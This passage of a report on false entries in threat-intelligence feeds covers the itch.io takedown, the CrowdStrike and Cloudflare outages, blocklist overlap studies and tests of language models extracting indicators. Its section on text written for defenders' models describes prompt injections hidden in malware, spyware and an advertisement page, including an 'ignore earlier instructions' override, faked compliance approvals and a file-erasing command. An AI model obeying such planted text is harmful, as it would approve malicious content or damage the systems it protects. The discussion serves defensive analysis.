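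5. Corcoran got an automatic alert, could not reach the registrar by email, and complained on social media. The registrar restored the domain the same day.

The servers kept running throughout. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that people could still open the site by typing its IP address, and that the domain was back by 7 a.m. US Eastern time.

Each company blamed someone else. Funko said its partner, BrandShield, had found a page "imitating the Funko Fusion development website" and had asked only for that page's removal. BrandShield agreed and said the service providers had decided on the shutdown. The registrar told Polygon that it had reinstated the domain "after the registrant finally responded to our notice", according to Game World Observer (2024). Corcoran had responded days earlier, but the reply may never have arrived. Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield'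 Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications* quotes Corcoran as saying that the registrar's owner later reported never receiving it.

BrandShield's defence is weaker than it sounds because, even if it asked for only one page to be removed, it sent the request to a registrar. A registrar controls a domain name and not the pages under it, so it can only pass a complaint to the owner or disable the whole domain. The registrar's mistake was failing to open the reported address before it acted, which would have shown that the page had been gone for about five days.

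The AI's role is much less clear. Itch.io blamed "trash" AI software in its first post. Corcoran later guessed that BrandShield had orders to remove every unauthorised use of the brand, and that it alleged fraud because an ordinary copyright complaint would have taken longer. BrandShield told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content, but Gizmodo could not establish what that content was (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*). BrandShield's chief executive told The Verge that the AI only reports what it finds, and that a team of "Cybersecurity Threat hunters and IP lawyers" decides what to do.

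If that is right, the AI may have found a real use of Funko's brand and a person may have chosen the label "fraud and phishing". In that case, the false report got through a human check. The software may also have chosen the label, and the reviewer approved it without opening the page. Techdirt found no explanation for the label in any of the coverage. No one has established whether a person at iwantmyname disabled the domain. Corcoran only assumed that a ticket nobody had closed went to an automatic system.

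Despite this, at least one database records the AI's error as a fact. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its entry *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024) has an AI-written summary. According to the summary, "Funko's AI-powered anti-phishing software, BrandShield" mistakenly flagged itch.io as a phishing site. The summary thus presents Corcoran's allegation as established and wrongly attributes BrandShield's product to Funko. The AI also assessed 14 news articles about the takedown separately. One assessment described the phishing report as a possible hallucination, and another classified the event as not an AI incident because the article mentioned no lasting damage. The OECD labels these texts as AI-generated and says they are not its official views. But a researcher who counted AI failures from the database would include this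 one, and a program that read only the summary would get no indication that the error is only alleged.

### Two updates that went everywhere at once

The itch.io report affected one website. Two security companies caused much larger failures in 2024 and 2025 by sending files they had produced themselves to their whole networks. Neither case involved hostile text or a language model, but a detection rule written by a model would go out through the same kind of channel.

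CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sends detection content, which tells the sensor what behaviour to look for, separately as configuration data. This lets the content reach computers quickly when attackers change their methods, but in July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release it in stages.

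In February 2024 CrowdStrike had added a new type of rule, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's own code supplied only 20 values:

```
definition of the rule type    21 fields
validator                      checks new rules against 21 fields
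sensor                         supplies 20 values

rules before 19 July           field 21 = anything        works
new rule on 19 July            field 21 = a set pattern   crash
```

The mismatch made no difference for months because CrowdStrike's testers and the people who wrote the first rules had all put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The sensor therefore never needed to look up a 21st value. The company released content of this type once in March and three times in April, and all of it worked. On 19 July it released a rule with a specific pattern in the last field. The sensor tried to look up a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

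Several checks could have caught this. When CrowdStrike built the sensor, no tool compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard. A stress test in March covered the rule type, but its test rule accepted any value, and CrowdStrike did not repeat the test for each later rule. The last check was the validator, a program that examines content before release. It confirmed that the new rule matched the definition but did not run the rule on a sensor.

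CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected afterwards but did not repair those that had already crashed. Staff at first had to repair these by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

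CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every field with non-wildcard values and tests each new rule individually. New rules go first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups, with a pause at each stage to collect data. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 customers could also lock computers to a particular version of the content and update critical machines later than test machines. The sensor could also recognise repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to safe mode.

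Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 unfolded in a similar way but had a different cause. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. A database query generates a new copy of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it to its entire network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

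Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let the account that ran the query see a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to use, so it began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handled traffic had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit. The code that loaded the file did not handle this case, so the program stopped and visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages.

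An automated test detected trouble at 11:31, but engineers did not stop new copies of the file until 14:24, partly because only some copies were bad. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, and a query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down, although it runs on another company's equipment. Once the engineers had identified the file as the cause, they put an earlier version in the distribution queue, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

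Some customers did not see error pages because Cloudflare was still replacing its traffic-handling software, and their traffic went through the older version. That version kept running when it received the bad file, but it gave every request a score of zero, which customers' bot-blocking rules treated as a bot. Cloudflare writes that these customers "would have seen large numbers of false positives", but gives no count. The zero meant that the model had not produced a score, but the blocking rules could not distinguish this from a judgment that the request came from a bot.

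The outage also made some false clearances more likely. Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputations and became worse at detecting spam, though the company observed no critical effect on customers.

Nothing checked the file the query produced before it reached the network. Cloudflare had trusted the file because it came from its own systems, and one of the company's first resolutions was to check such files as strictly as user input. That work was unfinished when a second outage occurred on 5 December. Cloudflare had hurried out a change to a security tool to protect customers from attackers who were about to exploit a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that followed, reports that traffic failed for 28% of the applications behind its network. Cloudflare had a decent reason to act quickly in both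 cases, so telling companies to slow down does little to solve the problem.

Cloudflare (2026) says that it finished the work in April 2026. Its old system could deliver a configuration change to 90% of its servers within seconds. Most such changes now go out gradually, and a program reverses them if error rates rise. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps the last good one. Cloudflare also decided, for each product, whether to let traffic pass or refuse it when there is no good file. The bot filter lets traffic through unscored, accepting false clearances to avoid false blocks, which seems right for a website that would rather serve a few bots than turn everybody away. The company expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

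Gradual release works well for failures like these because they are easy to notice. If computers crash or error pages multiply in a small first group, a monitoring program can stop the rollout. CrowdStrike also hopes to catch sudden jumps in false detections this way. But a rule that wrongly blocked one payroll company's address would probably cause no such jump. Most computers in the first group would never contact that address, and the few refused connections would look like correct blocks.

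Format checks don't catch false content. A stricter validator would have stopped CrowdStrike's rule, and a size check would have stopped Cloudflare's file, but a blocklist entry with a false address still has the right number of fields and the right length.

### Text written for defenders' models

Since 2025, security researchers have also found text aimed at the AI systems that examine files and web pages. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, malware that surfaced in June 2025. Its author had included a passage in plain English telling any AI model that read the code to ignore its earlier instructions. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the aim was to have the model classify the file as harmless.

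The attack failed against the several models on which the researchers tested the sample. The file looked more like an experiment or a single component than a finished weapon, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author had added the passage. The attempt shows that by mid-2025 at least one malware author expected an AI to read the code. But it was a single crude text tested against the models of that time, so better attempts might succeed.

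A year later, another malware author tried a less direct approach. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of spyware that begins with a block of text of a kind that models refuse to deal with. The text has no function in the program. Some scanners pass the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, and the model may then refuse to continue, become confused, or give a verdict before it reaches the malicious code. The text doesn't affect older methods, which search the file for known patterns or run it and watch what it does.

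The harm from a refusal depends on how the receiving program handles it. A program that looks only for a list of problems may let the file through when the list is missing. Cloudflare's older software had the opposite fault, because it treated a missing score as the score of a bot. If a scanner instead held the file for an analyst after a refusal, the forbidden text would help expose the attack, because very few harmless programs begin with a page of such text.

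The largest collection of such attempts is in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Earlier real-world examples had mostly been minor, such as hidden lines in job applications that ask an AI to recommend the candidate. On live websites, Unit 42 found pages with more serious aims, and counted 22 techniques for building or hiding the text aimed at the AI.

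One page was written to target an AI that reviews advertisements. It sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and a reviewer that had not been manipulated would have rejected it. Its code contained 24 attempts at prompt injection, which the attacker had labelled by method. Some of the text was invisible because it had zero size, matched the background colour, or was placed far outside the screen. Some was encoded, repeated in several languages, or broken into pieces that a keyword filter would miss. A script added more text after a delay, when a scanner might already have finished checking the page. One attempt imitated the end of the reviewer's data record and then added a new field containing an approval.

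Most of this effort went into hiding the message. The message itself was a simple claim that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, with an order to approve it. A model that didn't follow the order might still treat the claim as true. Unit 42 found the same pattern on other sites, where attackers mostly relied on false authority and rarely on clever techniques.

Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement review, but its evidence shows only an attempt. The team writes that it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working advertisement checker. The page was online, but that does not show that an AI reviewer read it, let alone approved it. No blocklist, rule or response is known to have changed because of it.

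The article's severity ratings also need care, because Unit 42 can rarely see the result of an attempt and so rates it by what the attacker wanted. It rates as "critical" a hidden comment on one site with instructions for AI agents to delete their database. The comment could only do damage if it reached an agent that reads strangers' web pages, follows instructions in them, and has permission to delete a database. Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect such pages, so it has an interest in making the threat look large, but the article names the websites, so other researchers can check the findings.

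Another page in the collection, closer to a security team's work, contains text meant to stop AI systems from analysing the page or extracting its data. The text includes a command that would erase the computer's files if an agent ran it. A program that collects security blogs overnight could load such a page without anyone choosing it. If the program can only read and summarise, at worst it would fail to process that one page. The command is dangerous only to an agent that can run commands, and a program that collects text hardly needs that ability.

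At the top of its article, Unit 42 also asks AI agents to treat the examples as educational, not to obey them, and not to follow the links in the list of indicators. This is sensible, because a report about prompt injection has to describe prompt injections, and the systems that extract data from such reports will read those too. But a well-built system would ignore Unit 42's request along with the attackers' instructions. The request helps only if the model obeys instructions it finds on a web page, which is the weakness the article warns about.

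The malware, the spyware and the advertisement were all attempts to get something harmful past a model. In the older cases of poisoned blocklists and antivirus labels, almost all the recorded damage came from false blocks. The difference probably comes from who wrote the malicious content. A scammer or malware author earns money when a page or file gets through, and gains nothing when somebody else's site goes down. Someone with a grudge against a site does gain from getting it blocked, but has had ways to do that without AI since at least 2007.

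Successful attempts of this kind would be easy to miss. If an AI reviewer had approved the advertisement for military glasses, its log would record an ordinary approval. Unit 42 can see web pages but not the decisions of the systems that read them, so the fact that it had found no successful attempt by March 2026 is only weak evidence that there was none. The advertising companies could learn more by searching approved pages for hidden text and comparing their reviewers' approval rates for pages with hidden text and similar pages without it.

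## Measurements of working threat feeds, and how far one false entry travels

Researchers can estimate how common false entries are by subscribing to many feeds and comparing them. In the most thorough comparison, now dated, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019, *Reading the Tea Leaves*) collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some were free public lists, and others came from paid services or from an exchange that Facebook ran for security companies. The main result was that the feeds had little in common, and later, smaller studies found the same.

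### How much feeds overlap

Li and colleagues grouped the address feeds by the kind of attack each was labelled as listing. Among feeds of addresses that scan the internet for vulnerable computers, 73% of addresses appeared on only one feed. The share was 88% for password-guessing and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and malware servers. The overlaps were much the same in 2016.

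Paid feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. The comparison covered indicators for 22 groups of attackers, according to *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), and found an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0%, according to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026). Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

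*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) checked three free lists of malicious domains against a week of real lookups from June 2025, on a network that serves hundreds of research and educational institutions. Users had looked up 1.79 million different names. One list would have blocked 2,907 of them, another 236 and the third 27, and none of the names was on all three. One curator kept blocking a popular domain that another deliberately left open. It was hard to tell who was right, because the lists gave no easy way to find out why a domain was there.

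Low overlap between feeds could mean most entries are wrong, or that each feed covers a different small part of the attacks. Li and colleagues tested this for scanning with a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses where unexpected visitors are probably scanners. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scan feeds together contained only 1.7% of these, but the telescope data confirmed 85% of the addresses in the feeds. For scanning, poor coverage explains the low overlap much better than false entries do. A program that blocked only addresses listed in at least two feeds would discard most of the correct entries.

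Poor coverage also causes false clearances. *BotScan* (2026) identified 382 live servers as controlling hijacked devices, then checked what working services reported about them. On VirusTotal, no engine flagged 82 of the servers. URLhaus, a public list of malware sites, was missing 115. IBM's X-Force service had the worst result, with 302 counted as benign, but *BotScan* counted every server below a certain risk score as benign, and a low score may only mean that IBM had no information about the server. A program that treats "not listed" as "safe" would have cleared many of the 382 servers.

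### How often entries are wrong

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious, so Li and colleagues estimated the minimum number of errors by looking for addresses that should never be on a blocklist. They took 12,009 websites that had stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study, and found addresses belonging to these sites on 21 of the 47 feeds. The sites included GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. The paid service's malware feed also listed 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks (CDNs), which deliver many companies' websites from shared servers. Some criminals use CDNs, but blocking a CDN address also blocks the other websites that share it.

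Another check was for addresses that no network was using at the time. Of the 47 feeds, 33 had at least one, and in 13 they made up over 1% of new entries. In one spam feed the share was 78.7%, probably on purpose, because some spam lists include unused ranges that criminals control. Unused addresses also made up over 1% of new entries in two of the nine password-guessing feeds, even though guessing a password requires a completed connection, which is impossible from an unused address. Forged packets like those in the Tor attack could have put them there.

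Hash feeds contained few known harmless files. Facebook's feed had 944,257 hashes, of which just over 1,000, well under 1%, belonged to known software. The harmless files found across the feeds included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. Each such entry still carries the same risk as a listed PowerShell hash.

An entry can also be correct and still block a legitimate business, like the bakery's website in the Papermoth example. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.52 million domains flagged on VirusTotal between January and May 2026, and classed 10.7% as legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. The classification is rough because it treated any flagged domain that was popular or at least three years old as compromised, and age alone decided 97% of these cases. The group may therefore include old domains that attackers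 bought and harmless sites that scanners flagged by mistake.

### How long entries stay, and who shares the address

In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020 to find out how often a listed address belonged to more than one person.

People can share an address at the same time, as when a household or a whole mobile network connects through one. The researchers looked for such addresses by contacting users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If two BitTorrent programs with different identifiers answered from one address at once, at least two users were sharing it. To find addresses that pass from one customer to another, the researchers used logs from small measuring devices in people's homes to identify areas where a device's address changed daily.

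About 60% of the lists contained at least one simultaneously shared address, and 53% contained a reassigned one. Shared addresses stayed on a list for ten days on average, and reassigned ones for three. If an address changes hands daily, most of a three-day block falls on customers who did nothing wrong. The longest listing lasted all 44 days of the second observation period, so it may have lasted longer.

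Ramanathan and colleagues found at most 78 users behind one address, and only two behind most shared addresses. They could count only people using BitTorrent at that moment, so the true numbers are probably much higher. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used better data, from a large CDN. Over 40% of the CDN's traffic came from less than 2% of active addresses, and large providers can put hundreds or thousands of users behind a single address.

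*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses in its data hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. The Papermoth server, with 140 other websites at its address, would be unusual. But a single blocklist entry can cover a whole range of addresses. One popular list in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) had only 1,608 entries, which together covered 16.4 million addresses.

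Threat feeds have no standard time after which an entry expires. Li and colleagues found one feed that kept addresses for 90 days and another that kept them for 30. A third kept over 99% of its addresses for the entire study, which lasted nearly eight months. Some feeds only list new sightings, and the recipient decides when to stop blocking.

Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Respondents used an average of two paid lists and ten public ones. They had answered a request on professional mailing lists, so they may not be typical of all operators.

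### How vendors' verdicts follow one another

Antivirus verdicts behave very differently from address feeds because many companies judge the same files and can see one another's verdicts. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises an experiment in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. Five groups of engines tended to change their verdicts at similar times. The researchers modelled which engines changed a verdict to match other companies, and concluded that copying was widespread. Copying also occurred in Kaspersky Lab's test with 10 falsely labelled files.

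Engines can also agree without anyone copying. *MalDICT* (2023) counted 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, and other products had the same owner. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to someone deciding whether to block a file, because the matching verdicts come from one judgment in either case. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts related products as a single vote when they give the same label. This works only for relationships that are publicly known. In the university case, the flags from 17 of 95 engines may have reflected far fewer than 17 separate judgments about the domain.

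Detection rules spread by copying too. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) studied rules in YARA, a common format for describing patterns in files, and found 8.4 million rules across 1,853 public collections, the vast majority of them duplicates. People had pasted the rules into their own collections instead of linking to the originals, so if an author corrects a rule, the old version stays in every collection whose maintainer doesn't notice the correction.

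The evidence that address feeds copy from one another is inconclusive. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses on one small list of password-guessing attackers also appeared on a much larger list, which had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. The small list may have copied the large one, or the large list may have drawn on more sensors and so recorded the attackers sooner.

### A harmless file sent to 30 vendors

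Comparing feeds shows that two lists contain the same entry, but rarely how it got there. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, solved this by marking files so that they could follow them:

1. They wrote a program that imitated a keylogger, which records what a person types, but made it harmless.
2. They uploaded a different copy to each of 30 security vendors.
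3. Whenever somebody ran a copy, it contacted a domain that the researchers owned. The full name it looked up contained a code for that copy and that run.
4. The program also left behind a new copy of itself, which carried the codes of the earlier runs. If another company ran the new copy, the researchers could see the path it had taken.

Vasan and colleagues cite figures that 67% of vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. The 67% comes from the 20 files out of 30 that were run, but only 17 vendors ran the file they had been sent, and other companies ran the other three. The paper's list of connections includes eight vendors whose files reached at least one other company, but the 17% seems to count only the five whose files reached 14 or more. All 30 vendors accepted files for free, and companies that charge for private analysis may share less.

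A false entry's reach depends heavily on which vendor receives it first. Most vendors passed the file to nobody, but the copy given to one large platform ran 507 times and reached 37 other groups of machines. The researchers told companies apart by the traces their machines left, so some of these groups may belong to the same company.

On average, 27.5 antivirus engines flagged the harmless program as malicious, which is understandable because it was meant to look like a keylogger. The errors were harder to excuse in a later test, where the researchers wrapped WinRAR, a popular file compression program, in a layer of compression and encryption that malware authors also use. Between 31 and 40 of 72 engines flagged the result.

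The verdicts led to action against the researchers' domains. DNS services blocked some of them, in one case within an hour, and the registrar suspended several after 8 to 11 days. In one case the researchers traced, the registrar publicly gave a blocklist as its reason. These domains averaged only about one malicious verdict each. Galloway and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of verdicts and the action taken, but they had only nine domains, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship.

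The researchers treat the blocks as a sign that sharing works, which is fair because they had tried to make the files look dangerous. But the domains were harmless, so the experiment also measured how quickly a false report can take a domain offline. Every file and web request included a link that companies could use to opt out of the study. A company might reasonably ignore the link, since malware could carry the same notice, but its presence suggests that no one looked very closely before the domains were suspended.

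### A model of false alarms and agreement

The model below uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Suppose a program checks 1,000,000 values, such as addresses from a day's traffic, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

```
malicious and flagged    1,000 × 0.99   =   990
harmless and flagged   999,000 × 0.01   = 9,990
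precision              990 / (990 + 9,990) = about 9%
```

About ten of every eleven blocks would be false, even though the program is right 99% of the time, because harmless values are so much more common than malicious ones. To reach a precision of 90%, the program could flag only about 1 in 9,000 harmless values. On a list where one value in ten is malicious, as might be true of the addresses in a threat report, the same program would have a precision of about 92%.

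A natural remedy is to block only items that several sources list. Let *q* be the probability that a source wrongly lists a given harmless item. If *k* sources err independently, the probability that all of them list it is q^k. With q = 0.01 and three sources, this is one in a million.

Now suppose each later source copies the first with probability *c*, and otherwise judges for itself. Once the first source has made the mistake, each later one repeats it with probability c + (1 − c)q. The probability that all *k* sources list the item is therefore:

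```
q × (c + (1 − c)q)^(k − 1)

with q = 0.01, k = 3, c = 0.5:
0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01)^2 = about 0.0026
```

This is about 2,600 times the probability without copying. Applied to the million values above, with each source as accurate as the original program, the three rules give these results:

| Rule for blocking | Malicious values blocked | Harmless values blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
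| One source lists the value | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Three independent sources list it | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Three sources list it, and the later two copy the first half the time | 980 | 2,548 | 28% |

Three sources that sometimes copy are still better than one, but nowhere near as good as three that don't.

Li and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of *q* for the addresses of popular websites. The websites in their study had 42,436 addresses, and the 47 feeds listed them 904 times in total, or about 19 times per feed on average. So *q* was about 0.0005 over the eight months, a twentieth of the figure in the model. The risk could well be higher for an obscure payroll company, because list maintainers are especially likely to protect famous websites.

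The value of *c* is much less certain. It must be small between most address feeds, because if *c* were 0.5, at least half of a feed's entries would also appear on another feed, and in most categories hardly any do. It could be large between antivirus engines, especially within a group that shares an engine. The studies establish that engines follow one another, but they do not give a probability for the formula.

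### How far an entry spreads

Suppose each list passes an entry on to *r* other lists on average. The first list passes it to *r* lists, those pass it to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is:

```
1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + ... = 1 / (1 − r)
```

With *r* = 0.5 an entry reaches two lists, and with *r* = 0.9 it reaches ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the entry spreads until no remaining list would accept it.

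For addresses, *r* seems to be low. In most of the categories that Li and colleagues studied, over 97% of entries appeared on only one feed. If the rest were on two feeds each, *r* would be at most about 0.03, even if all the overlap came from copying.

Files probably spread much further. Galloway and colleagues list 103 connections for their 30 vendors, or 3.4 per vendor. This average counts companies that ran a file, not lists that added an entry, so it doesn't measure *r*. Five of the vendors account for 99 of the 103 connections. A false verdict that starts at one of those five can go almost everywhere, but it goes nowhere from most of the others.

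The harm also depends on how many networks use each list and how long the entry stays. Suppose the payroll company's address gets onto two lists, and 100 networks load each of them. If both lists remove it after nine days, the average for all listed addresses in the study by Ramanathan and colleagues, the company loses 2 × 100 × 9 = 1,800 network-days of access. If the entries last 90 days, it loses 18,000. Researchers have measured how long addresses stay on public lists, but few networks disclose which lists they enforce, so the number of networks is mostly guesswork. It is probably the largest number in the calculation, since an address on only one popular list can still be blocked almost everywhere.

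### How a block becomes evidence

A false entry can also last longer because of the blocks it caused. In the payroll company's case, this could happen as follows:

1. A list adds the company's address because of the false claim in the Papermoth post.
2. An antivirus company copies the entry, and its verdict appears on VirusTotal.
3. Firewalls that use the list refuse connections to the address, and record each one as a blocked contact with a malicious server.
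4. When the entry is about to expire, a program checks whether the address still looks malicious. It finds the verdict and thousands of blocked contacts, and renews the entry.

In the model above, an item with a single listing has a 9% chance of being malicious. A program that mistook the copied verdict for a second independent listing would raise its estimate to 91%, and counting the blocked contacts as a third would raise it to 99.9%. The correct estimate would still be 9%, because nobody has learned anything new about the address since the first step.

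Parts of this loop exist in real systems. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes an email filter that stores each feed's report separately, so that the number of feeds listing an item "becomes a corroboration signal". Three of its five feeds come from the same organisation, abuse.ch. If a feed reports an item again with a lower risk score, the filter keeps the higher score. But it marks an item as inactive once the feed drops it, so a feed can correct a false entry by removing it.

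Expiry dates help only if renewals are based on fresh evidence. In some of the feeds that Li and colleagues studied, an address's expiry date is extended if the address is detected again before that date. This makes sense after another attack, but if the new detection is only another list's copy of the feed's own entry, the address might never expire.

Galloway and colleagues saw files circulate this way. One platform appears from network traces to have passed a file to a company in Germany, and it later received and ran a file that the company's analysis had produced. About half of all runs happened more than three days after the upload, mostly because of such circulation. The researchers warn that resharing can create an "illusion of consensus". No one has measured how often it keeps a false entry in circulation, but the researchers could adapt their method to do so by asking the first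 vendor to withdraw its verdict on a marked file and then counting how many other vendors withdrew theirs.

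## Experiments on accuracy with no attacker present

A language model can put a false entry on a blocklist with no attacker involved, by misjudging genuine evidence. Vasan and colleagues ran four experiments in 2026 to measure such errors in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. Organisations that don't want to send evidence of a break-in to another company can run GLM 5.2 on their own computers.

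Companies rarely publish the evidence behind their threat reports, so the researchers made their own. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and re-enacted five real intrusions on a network that resembled a small company's. Two analysts labelled the evidence separately and settled their disagreements. The researchers used a few of the inputs to refine their prompts, then tested the models on the remaining 45 sandbox reports and four intrusions. Each model processed every input three times, and an answer counted only if it appeared in at least two runs.

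### Picking indicators out of raw evidence

A sandbox report lists thousands of events, most of them ordinary system activity. The models had to find the indicators that came from the malware, which could be files, network addresses, registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database) or mutexes (named locks that a program can use to avoid running twice). The 45 reports contained 1,472 such indicators. For comparison, the researchers applied two fixed rules. One flagged everything in the report, and the other flagged only what the malware had created or modified.

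| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | False per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: everything recorded | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 334 |
| Rule: created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10.0 |

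Opus 4.8 averaged about 2.3 false indicators per report (105 over 45 reports) and about 8 correct ones. A service that processed 100 such reports a day and published everything the model found would add about 230 false entries a day. With GLM 5.2, it would add about 1,000, nearly one for every correct entry. These figures are based on a vote across three runs. A company that ran the model only once per report would probably publish more errors, because one-off mistakes would get through.

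Vasan and colleagues consider false entries worse than missed ones. Recipients use shared indicators as blocklists, so a harmless value causes trouble at every organisation that blocks it, while a missed indicator loses one chance to detect an attack. By that standard the models are much better than the fixed rules, but their output is still not good enough to publish without review.

The models did best on files, where their precision averaged 0.80. Their average over all kinds of indicator was only 0.67, so they must have done worse on network addresses, registry keys and mutexes taken together. This matters because firewalls block network addresses.

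The low recall may overstate how much the models missed, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical file paths that came from a single behaviour. A model that reported one of them may have captured most of what a defender needs. But the models tended to report values that looked malicious and to overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as files that the malware had changed inside the folders of legitimate software. A program that treated everything missing from a model's list as clean would therefore tend to clear the best-disguised files.

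### Naming the attackers' techniques

The models also had to name the techniques that each sandbox report showed, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

All three models scored 0.71 or 0.72, and the public collection of Sigma rules scored 0.16. The comparison puts Sigma at a disadvantage. Its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to convert the sandbox reports into that form. Almost half of the applicable rules are meant to detect suspicious program launches and command lines, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of either.

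Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 had nearly equal F1 scores but made quite different errors. Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 labelled techniques but also listed 161 that the evidence did not support, a precision of 0.59. GLM 5.2 found only 186 but listed 74 unsupported ones, a precision of 0.72. If a SOAR program chose its response according to the technique, GLM 5.2 would trigger fewer than half as many false actions as Opus 4.8.

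For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in some reports that contained evidence of it and named it in others that did not. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the techniques, and that the main difficulty seems to be deciding whether the evidence in a particular report supports naming them.

### Telling the victim's details from the attacker's

Before an organisation shares an incident report, it removes details that identify the victim. The researchers inserted an invented victim's details into published reports and asked the models to find them. The four test reports contained 92 of these details, including names, email addresses and internal network addresses. An address looks the same whether it belongs to the victim or the attacker, so a model has to infer whose it is from the surrounding text.

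The results depended on the instructions. When the prompt put the victim's privacy first, no model missed more than 3 of the 92 values it should have removed, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 other values that identified nobody. When the prompt put the report's usefulness first, GPT-5.5 missed 10 and Opus 4.8 missed 8. With that prompt, all three models left in the same three internal addresses.

A leaked internal address is mainly a privacy problem, but it could also cause a false block. Different companies use the same private addresses, such as those beginning with 10. If a recipient's program mistook the victim's internal address for the attacker's, it could block an unrelated machine on the recipient's network. Removing too much also does harm, because a recipient can't block an attacker's server if the model has deleted it from the report.

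### Valid files with false links

In the last experiment, the models converted an analyst's findings on each of the four intrusions into a STIX file. The standard's reference software could read every file, and each contained all the techniques and indicators from the findings. But the models also had to judge for themselves whether each program was malware or a legitimate tool that the intruder had misused, which techniques the intruder had used it for, and which file hash belonged to it. STIX expresses a program's techniques and hash as links between records.

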